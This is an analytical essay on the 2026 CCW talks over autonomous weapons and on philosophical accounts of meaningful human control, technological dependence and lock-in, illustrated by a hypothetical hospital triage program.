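| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that a human has in effect chosen the target |

States would agree on the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control required. For example, *if* a weapon only defends against objects *and* operates in a sufficiently structured setting, *then* a human must supervise it and be able to override it. A system that shoots down shells and missiles aimed at a military base could qualify for level 4 under this rule.

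The Israeli Harpy NG would need a human to choose each target unless it had an exception of its own. It also targets objects, in this case enemy radars, but it is an offensive weapon and can circle for up to nine hours looking for them. In that time, somebody may move a radar next to a school. Britain has already made a similar change to one of its missiles. An early version of the Brimstone searched for its own targets, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

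The scale ranks weapons by the human's position in the process, which is a weakness because people often approve what a machine proposes. An officer who picks from a list at level 2 may therefore exercise little judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to explain their suggestions and armies to train operators in the weapons' limits. Both measures should help, but a weapon's level doesn't show whether they have.

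Their scheme also differs from the ICRC's in how it treats a weapon that no rule mentions. The ICRC would allow it within general limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2. This difference matters a great deal in a forum that decides by consensus, where a single state can normally block a new prohibition. Under a strict default, a state could block only a new exception, but the same states would first have to accept the default.

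### The case against binding rules

Russia and the United States are the most prominent opponents of a new treaty. They can point out that existing law already requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Using an autonomous weapon in a situation where it can't meet these requirements is therefore already illegal, and it is not obvious why a treaty should forbid using one where it can. Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

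Russia also said that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has developed this argument. A robot feels no fear or anger, and its makers can program it to hold fire in doubtful cases and to aim more precisely. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems", including the difficulty of telling targets apart, so his argument supports continuing research more than it supports trusting the weapons armies have now.

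These governments do not reject human control. Russia called it important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose its form. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye similarly said that the references to control and human judgement in the experts' final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. There are practical reasons for such flexibility. A ship's crew under missile attack can't work like a unit searching a town, and states don't agree on which weapons are autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that one British definition covered only machines that understand a commander's broader intent, and no such machines exist, while the American definition arguably covers landmines.

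Military rivalry is another obstacle to giving up autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia has argued the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Sparrow expected armies to push one another into removing their operators, and a treaty might not stop them. Inspectors would find cheating hard to detect, because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

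States that resist a treaty can offer voluntary standards and national legal reviews of new weapons instead. These are not necessarily weak. Amoroso and Tamburrini examined an American directive that allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, but not to select humans as targets. They thought that if every state used such a policy in its reviews, it would do much to ensure meaningful human control. But senior American officials could override the directive, and another country could write a looser one.

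### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty answer that the law of war imposes duties on states and people, not on machines. ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, told journalists that some states want new rules to close a supposed accountability gap. This responsibility gap arises in criminal law because a war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, and perhaps nobody involved had either. The state could still pay compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this serves a different purpose from punishing a guilty person.

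Austria also argued at the September meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself, and a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. This was a direct reply to Russia, which wants to leave the form of control to states. If a government may decide that a few settings entered before launch are enough control, other governments have little basis for objecting.

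Supporters also think time is short. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, a newsletter article sympathetic to a treaty, mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The security argument can also favour restraint. Fast autonomous weapons on two sides might react to each other and start or widen a war before anyone could stop them, so a state might be safer if both sides had to keep a human involved. That state would need a way to know whether the other side was complying, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini include transparency and verification in their treaty outline.

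The claim that existing law is enough would be more convincing if its defenders were willing to write down what that law requires. A state that already keeps its weapons under human control would lose little by promising to do so. But this argument supports only part of the ICRC's proposal. The ICRC says openly that a treaty should do more than restate existing law, and a ban on targeting people would forbid some attacks that might otherwise be lawful. States can reasonably disagree about whether having a simpler rule that is harder to evade justifies forbidding those attacks.

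### The ban on blinding lasers

The members of the CCW have already given up a weapon before it came into regular use. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol that forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The United States and China had both developed portable lasers that could damage eyes, but no army had made them standard equipment. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban for years, and the American military dropped its opposition shortly before the final negotiations.

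Campaigners like this precedent because it shows that states can act before a weapon spreads, through the same convention and with the major powers taking part. The protocol is also narrow. It lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these may accidentally blind someone, and it doesn't forbid states to develop or make blinding lasers. The ICRC's proposal is similarly selective and would ban autonomous weapons that target people but not missile defences.

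The comparison with blinding lasers is weaker in other respects. Armies lost little by giving up the lasers because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Autonomy offers speed and resistance to jamming, which are harder to replace. The laser ban also applies to weapons designed to cause a particular injury, which doctors can recognise, whereas an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a drone with a human operator. And states banned blinding lasers when hardly anyone depended on them, but armies already use several kinds of autonomous weapon. The precedent is most useful for weapons that hunt people, if states ban them before armies come to rely on them.

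### Why "context-appropriate"?

Some states wanted prohibitions, but the experts spent much of their time on how to describe the control that lawful weapons need. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" sounded less political than the older one, and it left open *when* a human must exercise control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, records that In den Bosch asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether "context-appropriate" means people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

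The phrase is acceptable both to states that want a human to approve each attack in a town and to states that want their missile defences to fire by themselves. The ambiguity that helped them agree could also let an army call almost any amount of control appropriate to its context, unless the text adds details. In August 2026, the ICRC therefore urged states to keep the draft's specific measures explaining how people should exercise control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots kept the older wording in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which says that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control".

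Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that In den Bosch also moved the phrase from a part of the draft about existing law to a part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move bears on the main dispute because if existing law already requires such control, every state must provide it now, whereas a new requirement would bind only the states that agree to it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It includes a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The August draft already lacked a ban on targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

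### The November 2026 conference

On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that nine countries abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

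That vote doesn't mean 163 countries want a binding treaty, because an instrument can be voluntary. Automated Decision Research tracks states' positions for the campaign, and its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 that had at some point expressed support for a binding instrument. Only 76, including 70 that belonged to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. China was not among the five states that voted against the resolution, but in September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

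The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol within a year, and a Peruvian diplomat chairing the relevant committee had proposed two years. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week. Russia and the United States then pushed for weaker wording, and the majority gave way in stages to keep them on board. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

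The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any state can block a binding protocol. In a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

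Both reactions are understandable. The previous mandate, from 2023, asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", so drafting the instrument itself is progress. But the new wording does not commit states to give up any weapon or accept a particular standard of control. Governments that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but the countries whose weapons worry them most probably would not join.

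### What the American and Chinese leaders said

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

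Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike, one who watches and can shut the weapon off, or one who set its limits an hour earlier and is no longer watching.

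## Is the ability to refuse a technology a form of control?

In Geneva, states argued about how to control autonomous weapons and whether to have them at all. Most people would say both questions are about control. Yet a system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions even if nobody could stop using it, because the conditions come from a theory of responsibility that deliberately does not require the power to do otherwise. Whether the ability to refuse a technology is a form of control therefore depends partly on whether the theory was right to leave out that power, and on whether control matters only because of responsibility.

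### Steering without a choice of direction

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses a driving lesson to distinguish two kinds of control. The car has a second set of controls for the instructor. The learner wants to turn right and steers the car round the corner. The instructor does nothing, but if the learner had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have taken the car to the right himself. The learner has guidance control, because she steers the car in the normal way. She lacks regulative control, which Fischer also calls control *over* the car, because that would also require the power to steer it somewhere else.

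In another version there is no instructor, and the steering is broken so that the car would go right whatever the driver did. She never finds out, because right is where she wants to go. The two cars are the same for the driver, but nobody has regulative control of this one, because nobody can choose its direction. Kuilman, who applies the driving lesson to AI, points out that the instructor in the other car does have regulative control (though a learner could still swerve before he had time to react).

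### Why philosophers gave up the power to do otherwise

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she was free to do something else. John Locke described a man who stays in a room because he wants to, without knowing that the door is locked. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar cases to argue that the principle is false.

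*The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Fischer, 2012) gives a modern version in which Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for someone other than Obama, the chip will make him choose Obama. Jones decides on Obama by himself, and the chip only monitors him. He could not have voted differently, but he seems as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the chip, since it never intervened. This suggests that responsibility depends on how an action came about, not on what else the person could have done.

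Fischer also gives an example that doesn't involve brain surgery. Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, jumps in and saves her. If he had considered walking on, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have made him jump in anyway. We still praise him, because the guilt played no part in what he did.

Steward (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and the Irrelevance of Physics*, describes another motive Fischer had for dropping the power to do otherwise as a requirement for responsibility. If causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and perhaps nobody can ever do otherwise. If responsibility required that power, it might therefore depend on what physicists discover about those laws. Fischer and Steward both find this very implausible, although Steward rejects his theory. Most of the problem goes away if responsibility requires only guidance control.

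Critics have looked for an alternative that Jones still has. He could have shown the brain activity that sets off the chip. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter, because Jones would not be doing it voluntarily. Keith Wyma offers a better alternative, based on a memory of learning to ride a bicycle. His father ran alongside with his arms around him, not quite touching. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled so badly that his father had to hold him up. He thinks the success was his because he didn't need that help. Similarly, Jones could have avoided responsibility for his vote by leaving the chip to produce it. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, answers that Jones would have avoided responsibility only by accident.

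Another objection is a dilemma. If Jones's earlier thoughts do not determine his choice, he can at least begin to choose another candidate before the chip reacts. If they do determine it, anyone who calls him responsible is assuming that determinism and responsibility are compatible, which is the point in dispute. Fischer replies that we need not decide straight away whether Jones is responsible, but only agree that if he isn't, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He also admits that a survey might find most philosophers who think about these cases unconvinced, and that some journals have stopped publishing articles about them.

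### What the two conditions inherited

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on guidance control, and they note that a person need not be able to bring about the imagined situations that test for it. Their account therefore requires that a weapon or a car would behave differently if the reasons changed, but not that anyone be able to choose whether to use it.

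Some of their remarks seem to require more. They say that a person in the loop may lack control because she has too few "options to influence the process". They also cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who wants a general to consider beforehand whether her staff could deactivate an autonomous weapon immediately. But the tracing condition requires only that somebody understand the system and her own responsibility for it, so a general who knew that nobody could deactivate the weapon might still satisfy it. Even if her staff could deactivate one weapon during an attack, her army might be unable to fight without such weapons.

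### A hospital that can't go back

Suppose a busy emergency department uses a program for triage, which means deciding which patients the doctors see first. The program uses each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to rank everyone in the waiting room by urgency. A patient who gets worse moves up. The program works as well for people who speak little English as for everyone else, and the hospital checks this separately. Each ranking comes with an explanation, and a nurse can change the ranking. The medical director understands what the program can and can't do, accepts responsibility for its mistakes and has the authority to correct them.

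The director of the emergency department can at any time switch off the program that ranks patients by urgency, but the department can't do its job without it. Ten years ago, twelve nurses ranked the patients. Two are left, which is enough to check doubtful rankings but not to sort 200 patients a day. Without the program, somebody with a heart attack might wait for hours behind people with sprained ankles. The neighbouring hospitals have also replaced nurses with a program and could not take the patients.

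The program meets both conditions. It responds to the facts and the relevant moral reasons, and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands it and will answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss a case like this, but their conditions, as worded, do not depend on how many nurses are left.

The hospital has even gained some control, since the staff now know at any moment who is waiting and how ill they are. Kuilman describes a "control paradox", in which people who gain control also risk losing more of it. A password manager gives its user better control over her accounts, but if she forgets the master password, she can't get into any of them.

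In Fischer's terms, the hospital has guidance control of its triage but not regulative control. Its situation is closer to the car with broken steering than to the driving lesson, because no one could return the department to triage by nurses. The lack of regulative control makes no difference as long as everyone wants the program. If the board renews the contract every year because the program saves lives, it is like the man in Locke's room who stays because he wants to, and it is fully responsible for the decision.

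But suppose the board has come to believe that the nurses did the job better, and renews the contract only because it can't replace the nurses. Frankfurt's argument depends on the chip doing nothing, whereas here the lack of an alternative causes the decision, so the argument doesn't show that the board is responsible for keeping the program. This is an inference, since the original cases are about individuals, but it seems important for institutions. Unlike the chip, dependence often affects what people do long before anyone tries to escape it. A supplier that knows its customer can't leave may raise the price, and managers may stop looking for alternatives that they couldn't adopt anyway.

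### Is "off" a normal state?

The hospital seems to lack some kind of control, and a 1984 definition by the philosopher Daniel Dennett may help to identify it. By this definition, a person controls a thing if she can drive it into whichever of its normal states she wants it to be in. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a discussion card for project teams at the British Ministry of Defence, quotes the definition and divides it into two requirements. The person must have intentions about what the thing does, and she must be able to make it do what she intends. "Off" is a normal state for most machines, so someone who can't turn such a machine off lacks part of the control she might have had.

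This does not obviously apply to the hospital, because the director can turn off the program by pressing a button. But she can't make the emergency department sort patients without it. The argument therefore needs two premises that Dennett's definition doesn't supply: that the department is what she is trying to control, and that working without the program is one of the department's normal states.

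The premise about normal states is harder to defend. Working without the program was normal ten years ago but isn't now. If "normal" just means usual, the director loses no control as the nurses leave, because the state she can no longer reach also stops being normal. By the same reasoning, a car without brakes would be under control once its owner got used to being unable to stop. We reject that conclusion because we think a car ought to be able to stop. The argument requires a similar judgement about hospitals, perhaps that an emergency department ought to be able to sort its patients when the computers fail. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it doesn't follow from the definition of control.

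Control also requires knowledge. The card cites Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* for the point that a user who doesn't know a device has an off switch can't be said to control it, even if a better-informed user could. The hospital's problem is worse because, although everyone knows where the switch is, in a few years nobody may know how to sort 200 patients by hand. But the card also says that control need not be absolute to be meaningful, so the hospital's inability to work without the program limits its control without eliminating it.

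### Reasons to stop

One can also argue from the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Some of those are reasons not to use the system at all. Patients might find it degrading for a program to rank them, or the supplier might turn out to be selling their records. If the hospital can't stop using the program, it seems unable to respond to such reasons. Its board could recognize them but not act on them, like the agoraphobic who knows she ought to help but can't leave the house.

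Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mostly discuss reasons for a system to behave one way or another, so we can only infer that the condition also covers reasons for not having the system. The inference seems reasonable because they ask whether people and machines respond properly together, and the board is one of the parts that has to respond.

Even so, the argument proves less than it seems to. Under the moderate responsiveness that Fischer requires, a person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, but she needs to act on a reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation only. The hospital easily passes this test. Its board understands the reasons against the program, and if the program started sending heart attack patients home, the director would switch it off at once, because no triage at all would be better. Fischer also describes a stricter standard, strong reasons-responsiveness,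 under which a person would act differently whenever she had sufficient reason to. He compares this to Nozick's idea of tracking what is best. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from Nozick, one could read their condition as the stricter standard.

The hospital may pass the stricter test too. Now that the nurses have gone, people would die if it stopped using the program, so the patients' dislike of being ranked by it is not a sufficient reason to stop. The board can listen to the complaint, weigh it correctly and carry on. It is responding properly to its reasons, but those reasons have changed because the hospital now depends on the program.

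Unlike the agoraphobic, who has a sufficient reason to go out but fails to act on it, the hospital's board can act on any sufficient reason. But far fewer reasons are sufficient than before. When the hospital had twelve nurses, the patients' complaint might have been enough for the board to stop using the program, but with two nurses it would take a disaster. The tracking condition leaves out this loss because it covers only the reasons as they stand at the time.

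### Somebody could have said no

Tracing responsibility usually leads back to a time when somebody had a choice. The drunk driver could have stayed sober, and the pilot locked into a faulty system could have stayed on the ground. The hospital board could have declined to buy the program, and later it could have replaced each nurse who left. If nobody could have refused at any stage, it is hard to see who would be responsible. The tracing condition therefore seems to presuppose that somebody once had the option to refuse.

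This is not part of the condition, and a follower of Frankfurt would deny it. She might say that the driver would be just as responsible for getting drunk if a hidden chip would have made him drink had he decided not to. This reply is fair, but it covers only obstacles that play no part in what happens. When someone acts *because* he has no acceptable alternative, we often look for the person who took the alternatives away.

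Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a well-known case of this kind, in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and says that all the prisoners will be shot if Jim refuses. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they hold the captain responsible because he created Jim's dilemma. A nurse who has to accept the program's rankings or leave 200 people unsorted faces a much milder version of that dilemma. On this reasoning, the people who put her in that position are responsible for the choice she faces.

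Looking only at the present can excuse people too easily. Fischer discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger who believes he could stop an approaching fire by lighting another in its path, but does nothing out of laziness. Unknown to him, his truck's fuel tank has leaked and his matches are wet, so he would have failed if he had tried. Fischer and McIntyre agree that he is not responsible for failing to stop the fire.

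Now suppose the hospital has an emergency plan under which nurses take over if the program breaks down, but nobody has updated it since the nurses left. The program fails, and the director doesn't try to use the plan. On Fischer's view, she may be to blame for not trying, but she is not responsible for the failure to sort the patients by hand, because that had become impossible. The hospital's dependence on the program would be her excuse, though a poor one if it had been her job to keep the plan workable. We can learn whether it was only by tracing the failure back to the years when the nurses were leaving.

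This is a good reason to ask who let the option disappear, but a weaker reason to think the option must still exist. A board that chose freely ten years ago can answer for the result today even if nobody can change it. But causing something is not the same as controlling it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, makes this point by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who fires a shell causes it to land where it does but can't redirect it on the way, as she could a remote-controlled aircraft. The old board's decision was more like firing a shell, and the present board has to deal with the result.

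### Power over one's own power

The philosopher Hans Jonas was more interested in people's control over their own power than in control over a particular machine. *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020) explains the three degrees of power that Jonas distinguished in his 1979 book, published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. First-degree power is power over nature. It becomes second-degree power when technology gains its own momentum and the people who supposedly hold the power can no longer choose whether to use it. Third-degree power, which Jonas called "power over the power", is the ability to limit oneself. He thought people needed to acquire it before a catastrophe stopped them.

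The hospital's ability to treat the sick is a first-degree power. The program has increased that power, but the hospital now has to keep using the program whether or not the board wants to, which resembles Jonas's second degree. To regain control in his sense, the board would have to be able to decide how far to rely on the program. Refusal is closer to being a form of control in Jonas's sense than under Dennett's definition, because for Jonas people control their own use of a power.

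Rosół describes third-degree power mainly as a reflective attitude that lets people understand technology's influence on them. This seems too weak, because in the passage Rosół quotes, Jonas wants a power that can *enforce* self-limitation. Reflection alone may not provide that power. For example, the hospital's board could discuss its dependence every month and still have only two nurses.

Applying Jonas to a single program is also an inference. He was writing about humanity's power over nature and the danger that humanity would destroy the conditions of its own survival. Even if humanity must be able to limit itself, it doesn't follow that every hospital must be able to give up every tool.

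Rosół adds that both enthusiasts and pessimists can make technological progress seem inevitable, and that this leaves nobody responsible for its direction. Matthias comes close to making it seem inevitable when he dismisses giving up learning machines as unrealistic. Kuilman similarly observes that much of the debate about values in technology is about how to improve it, not whether it is appropriate to introduce it at all.

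### Does control need more than responsibility?

Defenders of the original account can reply that meaningful human control was always meant to secure responsibility, and that responsibility does not require alternatives. On this view, the hospital has lost something valuable, but calling that loss a loss of control would be confusing. They are right that the director can answer for what the program does. But their reply relies on Frankfurt's cases, which remain controversial, and it assumes that control has only one purpose.

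Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject that assumption, since their control gaps are about unacceptable risk and can exist when nobody is to blame. They write about how people build machines, but one can extend the idea to how people depend on machines. However well the program works on ordinary days, the hospital's patients are in more danger than they would be with twelve nurses still there, because a week-long breakdown could kill some patients.

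Fischer's reason for dropping the power to do otherwise doesn't apply here either. He wanted to protect responsibility from discoveries in physics. But a hospital with twelve nurses can do without the program, while one with two can't, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. So someone can agree with Fischer about free will and still care whether a hospital is able to do without the program.

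Fischer thinks the dispute about alternatives reflects two views of what is valuable in responsible action. In one, we value making a difference to the world by choosing among paths that are really open to us. In the other, which he prefers, we value a kind of self-expression, which doesn't require any other path to be open. Self-expression is an attractive ideal for a person's life, but less so for a hospital board or a parliament, because the people such a body serves mostly want its decisions to affect what happens.

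### A veto steers nothing

Another objection is that refusing a thing is not a way of directing it. A passenger who can get out of a taxi doesn't drive it, and a patient who can refuse the program can't make it fairer. The objection is correct about people who can only refuse. They don't have regulative control, because it includes guidance control, which they lack.

But a hospital that can refuse a technology can often limit it too. With twelve nurses, the hospital could use the program only at night, or only for adults, and have nurses sort everyone else. These limits affect what the program does, and they require many of the same nurses that the hospital would need to give it up altogether.

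Even a bare veto can matter a great deal to someone who lacks it. Kuilman, who describes control partly as the ability to resist the control of others, gives the example of Yossarian, the American airman in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Yossarian wants to stop flying missions. He would be excused if he were insane, but his concern for his own safety is taken as proof that he is sane, so he has to fly. A right to refuse would give him control over whether he took part, though it would not let him direct the war or even choose his targets.

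### Who refuses when a society does?

The objection is harder to answer when a whole society is supposed to do the refusing. On Dennett's definition, whoever controls a thing must want it to be in some state, and a society doesn't want things as a person does. Some people in the region would like the nurses back, others prefer the program, and most have probably never thought about it. If the health ministry banned such programs, one might say that one group had got its way rather than that society had exercised control.

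However, the tracking condition faces the same difficulty, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a self-driving car to follow society's traffic rules, and members of a society disagree about what those should be. If a society can still use its public authorities to give a car reasons to follow, it should also be able to use them to refuse the technology, for example by keeping such cars out of a city.

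The objection does show that a society's refusal of a technology is not the refusal of each of its members. A ban would override patients who preferred the program. And even if a hospital could do without the program, it might not let individual patients refuse it.

It therefore makes sense to call the ability to refuse a form of control over whether to have a system and within what limits. People may lack this control even if they direct the system's everyday behaviour very well. Whether it is worth the salaries of ten more nurses is a separate question. It also requires more than the authority to decide. The hospital's board could vote tomorrow to stop using the program, but it could not safely do so until it had found and trained the nurses.

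## How do societies lose or keep the ability to do without a technology?

The hospital that can no longer sort its patients without a program came to depend on it without ever deciding to. After the board bought the program, nurses left one at a time, and each time it seemed sensible not to replace them. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain how reasonable decisions like these leave people with a technology they can't give up. Some groups have still managed to refuse a technology, at least for a while.

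### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing what they are and being able to change the technology. People rarely have that knowledge and that ability at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

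*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it would have been fairly easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now that the harms are obvious, change is difficult because of a process Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first one, so people can't change it without changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political cause, as groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and obstruct control.

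The European Environment Agency reviewed past hazards in 2001 and found that in many cases adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action, but either it did not reach the right people early enough or they discounted it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore does not explain every delay, because some decision-makers could have known and acted in time.

Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake should do only a little damage, which they can also undo quickly and cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe his practical advice to planners, which was to keep several technical options available, prefer those with low fixed costs, and build many small units instead of a few large ones.

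Collingridge also noticed that planners can create the dependence they are planning for. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the extra supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast, and the planners build again. Investing in efficiency or smaller stations then looks riskier.

Croy objects that nobody can know early on what it will cost to keep a technology easy to correct. In 1908, people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor air pollution, so they could not have estimated what monitoring would cost. Croy adds that some mistakes will be trivial, and that flexibility may not be worth pursuing when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy would settle for some easily corrected options among those under development.

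This is a good objection to giving up anything for flexibility, but people can often tell how hard a decision will be to reverse without knowing what might go wrong. The hospital's board could have estimated how long it takes to train ten nurses, even if it had no idea why it might want them back. It would have needed some idea of the possible harm only when deciding how many nurses were worth keeping.

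### A lead of twenty users

Collingridge described entrenchment, and the economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple mathematical model of one way it happens. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver only wants to be on the same side as the others. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all the drivers end up on it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it.

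In the best-known version of the model, which Arthur published in 1989, two technologies called A and B compete. Puffert, in *path dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives an example with numbers. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B. Each user values her favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, a user who prefers B compares:

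- value of A to her: 8 + 0.1*a*
- value of B to her: 10 + 0.1*b*

Someone who prefers B chooses A if 0.1 × (*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. This means that A must lead by more than 20 adopters. After that, everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

Users arrive in random order, so at first the lead goes up and down at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two barriers that always ends at one of them. With these numbers, it takes a little over 400 users on average. The technologies start with equal chances, but once A is ten users ahead, which can happen by chance, it goes on to win about three times out of four.

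The model also shows why the timing of an attempt to change course matters. When A leads by 25, a user who prefers B gains only 0.5 by choosing A instead, so a subsidy of 1 for B would change her mind. When A leads by 100, she gains 8, and the same subsidy is too small to change her mind. She can still choose B, but she gives up more by doing so with each additional person who chooses A.

In another version, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. B would be the better choice after 30 adoptions, but nobody adopts it, because each user in turn does better with A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters.

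The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often make such mistakes. They argue that if B is going to be much better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. They also challenged the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was at most two to six per cent more efficient. Puffert replies that people often can't tell early on which technology will turn out better, so they don't know which one to subsidise.

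People can get stuck with a good technology as well as with the worse one this dispute is about. More than half of the world's railway routes use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson was used to it from the coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the width has lasted because railways replace worn-out parts a few at a time, and new wheels have to fit the old track. The width may be fine, but a railway that wanted a different one would have great difficulty changing alone.

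In Arthur's model, users choose once and never switch, so it explains why newcomers join the majority better than why the hospital can't leave. Whether the hospital can leave also depends on what happens to the alternative when nobody uses it.

### What people forget

Kuilman describes how institutions and habits, as well as equipment, entrench a technology. Once many people use it, governments write policies for it and create bodies to manage it, which make it seem legitimate. Alternatives also disappear. Cars let people travel further in a day, so there was less need for inns and villages along the road, and it became harder to travel any other way.

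Skills can disappear too. When factories began to sell paint in tubes, far more people could afford to paint, but fewer artists knew how to make paint, and the quality of paint fell. A new technology can also stop research into alternatives. Antibiotics saved many lives, but most of the interest in treating infections with viruses that kill bacteria ended. Doctors now face bacteria that resist antibiotics, and nobody knows how effective the viral treatment might have become.

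People may eventually stop wanting the alternative to a technology. Kuilman borrows the idea of an "extinction of experience" from environmental research. People who spend less time in nature may become less willing to support its protection, which leaves less of it for the next generation to experience. Patients who have only ever known a program's rankings may not miss being assessed by a nurse, so the hospital would hear no complaints about a loss that older patients would have noticed.

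Kuilman thinks AI becomes entrenched faster than earlier technologies, because ChatGPT changed office work in about a year whereas railways and power grids took decades to build. AI systems also learn from existing data and tend to favour what is already common. But a technology can be adopted quickly without becoming entrenched. An office that started using a chatbot last year can probably manage without it, because its staff still remember how they used to work. Doing without it will be harder once the office has hired people who never worked that way.

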